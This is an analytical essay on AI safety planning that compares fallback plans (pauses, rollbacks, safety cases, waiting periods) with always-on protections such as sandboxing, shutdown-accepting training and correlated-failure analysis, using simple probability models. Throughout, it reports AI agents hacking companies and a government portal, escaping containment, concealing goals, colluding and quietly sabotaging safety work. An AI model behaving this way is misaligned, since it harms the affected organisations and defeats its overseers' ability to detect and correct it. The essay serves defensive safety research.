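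The way these cases became public exaggerates the contrast. We know about the early warnings because investigators examined what preceded a disaster. If OpenAI had successfully acted on a warning in the spring, we might never have heard about it. OpenAI has announced its pauses since July, but it would have less reason to announce a warning it decided to ignore. According to KTVU, Google disclosed only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

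The second reading still seems closer to the truth, because the response to similar evidence changed so much in four months and the obvious event in between was the attack. The change is real, but this reading means that willingness to act on a warning depends on what has already gone wrong, and it may fall again if a quiet year makes people less worried.

Whether a warning leads a company to act probably also depends on how much it has to give up to carry out the fallback plan. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. Nobody yet knows whether a leading company would stop for a year, or abandon its best model, on evidence that its rivals didn't find convincing.

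As a rough guess for late 2026, *a* might be 0.7 to 0.95 for a short pause after obvious misbehaviour, and 0.1 to 0.5 for a long, expensive pause based on disputed evidence. With the other values from the running example, the total risk is 0.10 to 0.13 in the first case and 0.15 to 0.19 in the second, compared with 0.2 with no fallback.

If a failure's first serious harm would be catastrophic, companies need to act on warnings before any such harm has occurred. OpenAI's record from May to early July 2026 is the best evidence we have about whether they would, and it is not encouraging. The Hugging Face attack may have made companies more likely to act on warnings about hacking. They might respond less readily to signs of a different kind of failure, such as a model quietly doing poor work on safety research.

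## Which protections work without anyone noticing the failure?

Some protections also cover failures that nobody notices, or that a company notices and ignores, but only if they are already in place when the failure occurs. One way to find them in a safety plan is to check whether each part would still help if the primary method failed and nobody knew.

Retraining, rolling back, pausing and switching methods only help if someone notices the failure. The same is true of monitoring and incident response, however good they are, because they are part of the process that triggers the fallback. A locked door works without detection because it keeps an agent out whether or not anyone suspects the agent.

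### Limits on what a model can reach

The simplest protection that works without detecting a failure is to limit a model's access and authority, for example by not letting an agent make payments. OpenAI says its research systems run each model in a sandbox that restricts its privileges, use a virtual machine to separate the work from the underlying computer, and use network controls to cut the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, but only the sandboxing would help against misbehaviour that nobody noticed.

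A barrier can also have a hole nobody knows about, as OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face attack. But developers can look for holes before anything goes wrong, as OpenAI now does with its teams of attacking agents. Looking for holes is easier than testing for hidden goals, because a successful escape is obvious. But it depends on the testing models trying their hardest and reporting what they find.

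Even a barrier that a model can eventually get round may delay harm, though the delay helps only if somebody notices the failure. In the earlier example, with 7 days to notice a fault and 10 to respond, lengthening the average time to harm from 30 days to 100 raised t from 0.58 to 0.85.

### How good does a layer have to be?

Let e be the share of the primary method's failures that a layer prevents from causing harm. The risk is p(1 − e) with the layer alone and p(1 − d × r) with a fallback alone, so the layer is better whenever

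e > d × r.

Suppose a fallback works 95% of the time once triggered, but its trigger detects only 40% of failures. The fallback then stops 38% of failures (d × r = 0.38), slightly fewer than a layer that stops 40% without needing to detect them. If the primary method fails with probability p = 0.2, the remaining risk is 0.124 with the fallback and 0.120 with the layer.

In the running example, where t = 0.8, a = 0.8 and r = 0.9, a layer that prevents 40% of failures prevents more than the fallback does whenever s is below about 0.69. For a narrow behaviour that a model conceals well, the rough estimate of s was 0.2 to 0.5, so the fallback would prevent only 12 to 29% of such failures.

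The layer's advantage grows if the worst failures are the hardest to notice. Take the earlier thousand failures, of which 900 were open and did one unit of harm each, and 100 were hidden and did ten units each. If s is 0.95 for the open failures and 0.1 for the hidden ones, the fallback prevents about 498 failures but only 550 of the 1,900 units of harm. A layer that stopped 40% of each kind would prevent fewer failures (400) but more harm (760 units).

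This comparison assumes that the layer works equally well against both kinds. A block on network access might, because it stops a connection whatever the agent's reason for making it. A filter for abusive language would do nothing about quiet sabotage.

A developer can use both the layer and the fallback. If they succeed independently, the risk is p(1 − e)(1 − d × r), or about 0.074 with the figures above.

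### Agents trained to accept shutdown

Thornley's POST training is an always-on measure if a developer uses it from the start, but part of its protection still needs a trigger. Suppose a POST agent has a harmful goal and nobody knows. If the training worked, the agent won't go to any trouble to avoid shutdown, so it has no reason to copy itself to another computer to survive. But it may do other harm until somebody decides to stop it.

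For that other harm, POST training mainly raises r by making a pause or rollback more likely to succeed. If resistance to shutdown would reduce r from 0.9 to 0.5, preventing it lowers the risk in the running example from 0.155 to 0.119 but does not change the floor of 0.110.

A developer could also give an agent a bounded objective, such as raising a shop's sales by 5% instead of as far as possible. Once the agent reaches the target, it has much less reason to do anything drastic, although it might still go to extremes to make sure it had reached it. The larger problem is that the agent must have learned the bounded objective. If the failure is that it learned some other goal, that goal may have no bound.

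### A system without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a more radical design, Scientist AI. As Dung and Mai describe it, one part forms theories about the world and another uses them to answer questions, stating how uncertain each answer is. The system doesn't plan or act. If the design works, the system has no hidden goal that auditors could miss.

Building AI without agency might not work. Dung and Mai mention that agency might emerge almost inevitably in a sufficiently capable system, whatever its designers intended. They also point out that a superintelligent chatbot could manipulate people into giving it more tools, and that people could misuse it.

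Bengio's group also suggests using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. This relies on detection, because the guardrail has to recognise a harmful action before it can block it. Blocking doesn't require an executive decision, so t and a could be close to 1, but the guardrail's effectiveness is still limited by its own s.

### Defences outside the company

Good ventilation slows the spread of an airborne disease whether the pathogen came from a bat, a terrorist or a misaligned AI system. Similarly, if Services Australia had already fixed the weakness in its Medicare portal, OpenAI's agent could not have used it to get in, and it wouldn't have mattered that OpenAI took weeks to find out.

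Some public defences also depend on someone noticing a problem. For example, doctors have to notice an outbreak before anyone can make a vaccine for it. But noticing that people are ill is usually much easier than noticing a flaw in a model, and nobody has to trace the illness to an AI system before treating it. These defences also protect people from companies that have no fallback plan. Their main weakness is that each covers only a particular kind of harm.

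### Failing less badly

Some researchers accept that alignment may fail and try to make the failure less harmful. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-Focused AI Safety*, observes that some futures in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity could contain enormously more suffering than others. He recommends identifying the futures we least want and steering AI away from them, instead of aiming only for one future we would like. He calls this a "fail-safe" approach and finds it promising because avoiding the worst outcomes might be much easier than getting everything right. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, use the term "suffering risks" for the possibility of severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

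In *Plan B*, Stastny (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. He considers training models that developers think "might still be misaligned" but "might have better properties". For example, a developer might train a model never to make threats, hoping it would keep this habit even if it turned out to have the wrong goals.

Such training leaves p unchanged but reduces the harm from each failure. If it removes a quarter of that harm, expected harm falls by a quarter whether or not anyone notices a failure. It passes the test, then, as long as the better properties survive.

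Caspar Oesterheld's backup utility functions, another proposal from 2016, are less clear-cut. A utility function assigns a value to each possible outcome, and an AI that uses one tries to bring about high-value outcomes. Oesterheld suggested giving the AI a second function to use if the first one fails. The proposal still depends on detecting the failure, but the AI has to do this itself.

How well that detector works depends on what has gone wrong. Suppose developers define the main goal by pointing to a file of human preferences. If the file is missing or contradicts itself, the system can find the error and switch to the backup, probably much faster than a company would. If the file is complete but describes the wrong preferences, the system will pursue the wrong goal without detecting a failure, because the file is its only standard of success. If 30% of failures are of the first kind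 and the backup works in 90% of those, it helps in 27% of all failures.

A fixed prohibition, such as a ban on threats, is always in force, so no one has to detect a failure and switch to it. But the developer instils it with much the same training that may have failed to instil the right goal. Gloor's argument gives some reason to hope it would hold anyway, because a simple rule could be easier to learn than the whole of human values. However, emergent misalignment shows that habits that look separate can break together.

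### When missing evidence stops the system

On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the brakes come on, even if nobody on board knows about the burst. A default-stop rule works the same way. It lets an AI system run only while there is evidence that the system is safe, so a lack of evidence stops it. Under a default-go rule, the system runs until somebody has evidence that it is unsafe.

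Suppose the evidence about a system is missing 30% of the time, perhaps because nobody ran the test or the results were unreadable. When the test produces a result, it wrongly clears 20% of misaligned systems and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Under default-go, a misaligned system runs if the evidence is missing or the test clears it, with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Under default-stop, it runs only if the test clears it, with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The table applies these rates to a thousand systems, with p = 0.2.

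| | Default-go | Default-stop |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned systems that run (of 200) | 88 (44%) | 28 (14%) |
| Sound systems stopped (of 800) | 56 (7%) | 296 (37%) |
| Share of running systems that are misaligned | 10.6% | 5.3% |

The default-stop rule keeps 60 more misaligned systems from running but also stops 240 more sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure and a needless stop would each do. A developer without evidence knows only p, so it should stop the system when p is above its threshold for acting on a warning. At p = 0.2, stopping is clearly right under the earlier threshold of about 2%, but running the system is the better choice for the company whose own threshold was 37.5%. That company would therefore have little reason to adopt a default-stop rule unless someone required it.

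Using p this way assumes that evidence is missing equally often for sound and misaligned systems. Default-stop looks better if misaligned systems are harder to test. It also looks better if the developer can get the missing evidence quickly, because a sound system then isn't idle for long.

Neither rule protects against a test that wrongly clears a system. If the test caught only 20% of misaligned systems instead of 80%, default-stop would still let 56% of them run. If the evidence were also easier to produce, and so missing only 10% of the time, that figure would rise to 72%. A developer who has a weak test but reliably produces the evidence could follow the rule and get little protection from it.

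### Safety cases

Most company policies are closer to default-go, because they take effect only once somebody finds a dangerous capability. If the company's tests miss the capability, the company carries on. One advantage of such policies, as Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out, is that people can agree on them while disagreeing about how soon the major risks will arrive.

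A safety case reverses this by requiring the developer to show that the system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write that safety cases come from safety-critical industries and that the debate about using them for the most advanced AI is still at an early stage.

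In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Requiring it during training, instead of just before release, makes sense because that summer's breaches involved models in internal tests. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

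卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the review would work. The document has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. A second staff member then writes a dissenting report that looks for gaps in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If something new might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security weakness, the company has to start its plan for pausing all affected training.

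Giving each reviewer a veto could help a good deal. If three reviewers each rejected a flawed case half the time, and judged independently, at least one would reject it 87.5% of the time. The reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so the true figure is probably lower. They would also reject sound cases more often than a single reviewer would.

One of the guidelines resembles a default-stop rule but works only if there is an alert. A run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert by a deadline. This protects against unanswered alerts, but if the monitor misses the misbehaviour, there is no alert and the run continues. It also doesn't help when someone acknowledges the alert and decides to continue the run, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June.

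The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning training, not the use of models inside the company or by the public. In an early reaction, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi wasn't sure the proposals would be enough, but thought they would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried them out in full. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

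Both leading companies have also delayed particular projects while they wait for evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. OpenAI also kept many tasks involving its Astra models paused until it had moved them to computers that met a stricter security standard. Anthropic delayed its next model after deciding to require better alignment and security than it then had. It will wait longer if it finds the improvements inadequate in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). In each case, the company that wants to proceed also decides what counts as enough evidence.

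### Permissions that expire

A system can go wrong after it has passed its review, for instance because the developer has trained it further or connected it to new tools. A permission that expires limits how long such a fault can go unchecked. Suppose that a permission lasts L days, that a fault appears at a random point during that time, and that serious harm follows after H days on average, with the same exponential waiting time as before. The chance that the permission runs out before the harm occurs is

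(H/L) × (1 − e^(−L/H)),

where the e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and not the effect of a layer. If H is 30 days, the chance is 0.89 for a permission that lasts a week, 0.63 for one that lasts 30 days and 0.17 for one that lasts 180.

Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed, under European rules, to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes what the model can do. Six months is too long for a fault that causes harm in a few weeks, though the revision requirement may prompt an earlier review. A schedule like this is a default-stop rule only if the model has to stop when a review is late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also applies mainly to released models and covers internal use only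 in some cases.

Renewal repeats the test, which may catch a fault that it missed before. If each misaligned system had a 20% chance of passing, independently each time, only 4% would pass twice. But if half of those that pass the first time have a kind of fault that the test can't detect at all, about 11% pass twice, and the share never drops below 10% however often the developer repeats the test. Renewal can catch the rest only if it includes new kinds of test.

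Anthropic is trying out a waiting period, which also runs on a fixed schedule. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days after a large jump in capability, which a regulator could extend. Mynavi News explains that the wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model.

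The wait begins whether or not anyone has noticed a fault, but someone must notice it before the wait ends, because the work then goes ahead by default. If noticing takes 7 days on average, researchers have an 86% chance of finding the fault within 14 days. If it takes 54 days on average, the time OpenAI took to document the Medicare breach, the chance is 23% within 14 days, 67% within 60 and 81% within 90. These figures support the longer waits, at least for faults that researchers are able to find.

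### What constant protection costs

A fallback uses few resources until it runs, whereas an always-on layer uses them every day, mostly on systems that are already sound. In the thousand-system example, the fallback runs for about 90 failures. If false alarms also trigger it for 80 sound systems, it runs 170 times. A layer that uses one unit of resources for each of the thousand systems then uses as much in total as a fallback that uses about six units per run.

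OpenAI's recent spending gives some idea of what companies will pay for. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, and that meeting the new security standards caused significant costs and delays. Delays may matter more than the expense. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

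Dung and Mai use "safety tax" to mean everything given up to make a system safe, including performance. The higher the tax, the more tempted developers are to skip the safety measure. Their extreme example is a proposal to build nothing more capable than the AI systems of 2010. Those systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but many developers would ignore the limit because better systems are so valuable.

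People may also remove a layer after years of paying for it, because a manager looking for savings will find a steady expense and no record of the disasters it prevented. If a developer has a 10% chance each year of dropping a layer, there is a 59% chance that it will still be there after five years. By then, a layer that stops 60% of failures is worth about as much as one that stops 35% and is sure to stay. Repeated small exceptions, such as extra access for one urgent project, can have the same effect without anyone deciding to remove the layer.

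### Protections that fail together

Dung and Mai's example of ten methods, each with a failure rate of one in ten, covers only complete independence and complete overlap. Most real sets of layers lie between these extremes, and a small overlap can account for most of the chance that every layer fails.

Suppose that a single condition, such as a model clever enough to fool everyone, occurs one time in a thousand and defeats all ten layers at once. This condition would cause only 1% of each layer's failures, but it would raise the chance that all ten fail to about one in a thousand, ten million times the figure for independent layers. Three layers would bring the risk down to about 0.002 and four to about 0.0011, so the other six would reduce it very little.

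Dung and Mai look for such conditions by checking seven alignment techniques against seven general failure modes. Three of the techniques are training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and training a strong model with a weaker supervisor. The other four are debate, representation engineering, Scientist AI, and iterated amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AI systems, trains a new system to match their combined work, and repeats the process.

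In the table, "yes" means the condition gives the technique a real chance of failing, and "?" means Dung and Mai found the answer unclear.

| Technique | High safety tax | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Work as hard to check as to do | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
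| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weaker supervisor | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

A developer who used the first three techniques together would still be exposed to five of the seven conditions. Unfortunately, these techniques are among the easiest to combine, because they all fit the way companies train models today. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses but a high safety tax. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that publicly funded projects, which face less commercial pressure, might be better placed to develop them.

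Debate and representation engineering are the most interesting pair because each covers most of the other's weaknesses. The only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous generalisation, in which a model behaves well in training but badly in unfamiliar situations. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model, or that the two techniques are compatible.

The table is a set of exploratory judgements, and Dung and Mai's written discussion is more pessimistic in places. They count extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI and say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. A "yes" doesn't indicate how likely the condition is or how often the technique would fail under it, so adding up the entries can't give a probability of catastrophe. The safety tax column also differs from the others, because a technique with a low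 tax can't make up for one with a high tax that a company never adopts.

How much an always-on layer adds to a fallback depends on how often both stop the same failures. If each stops 40% of failures, together they stop 80% when they never stop the same failure, 64% when they are independent, and only 40% when they always stop the same ones. A sandbox may add very little if it stops only the clumsy agents that monitors would have caught anyway.

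Developers could measure this overlap by planting faults in models and having auditors look for them. They could then run the models the auditors missed under the proposed limits, in a safe copy of the real environment, and count how often the limits prevent harm. Limits that stop 30% of these models may be more useful than limits that stop 60% of the models the auditors had already found.
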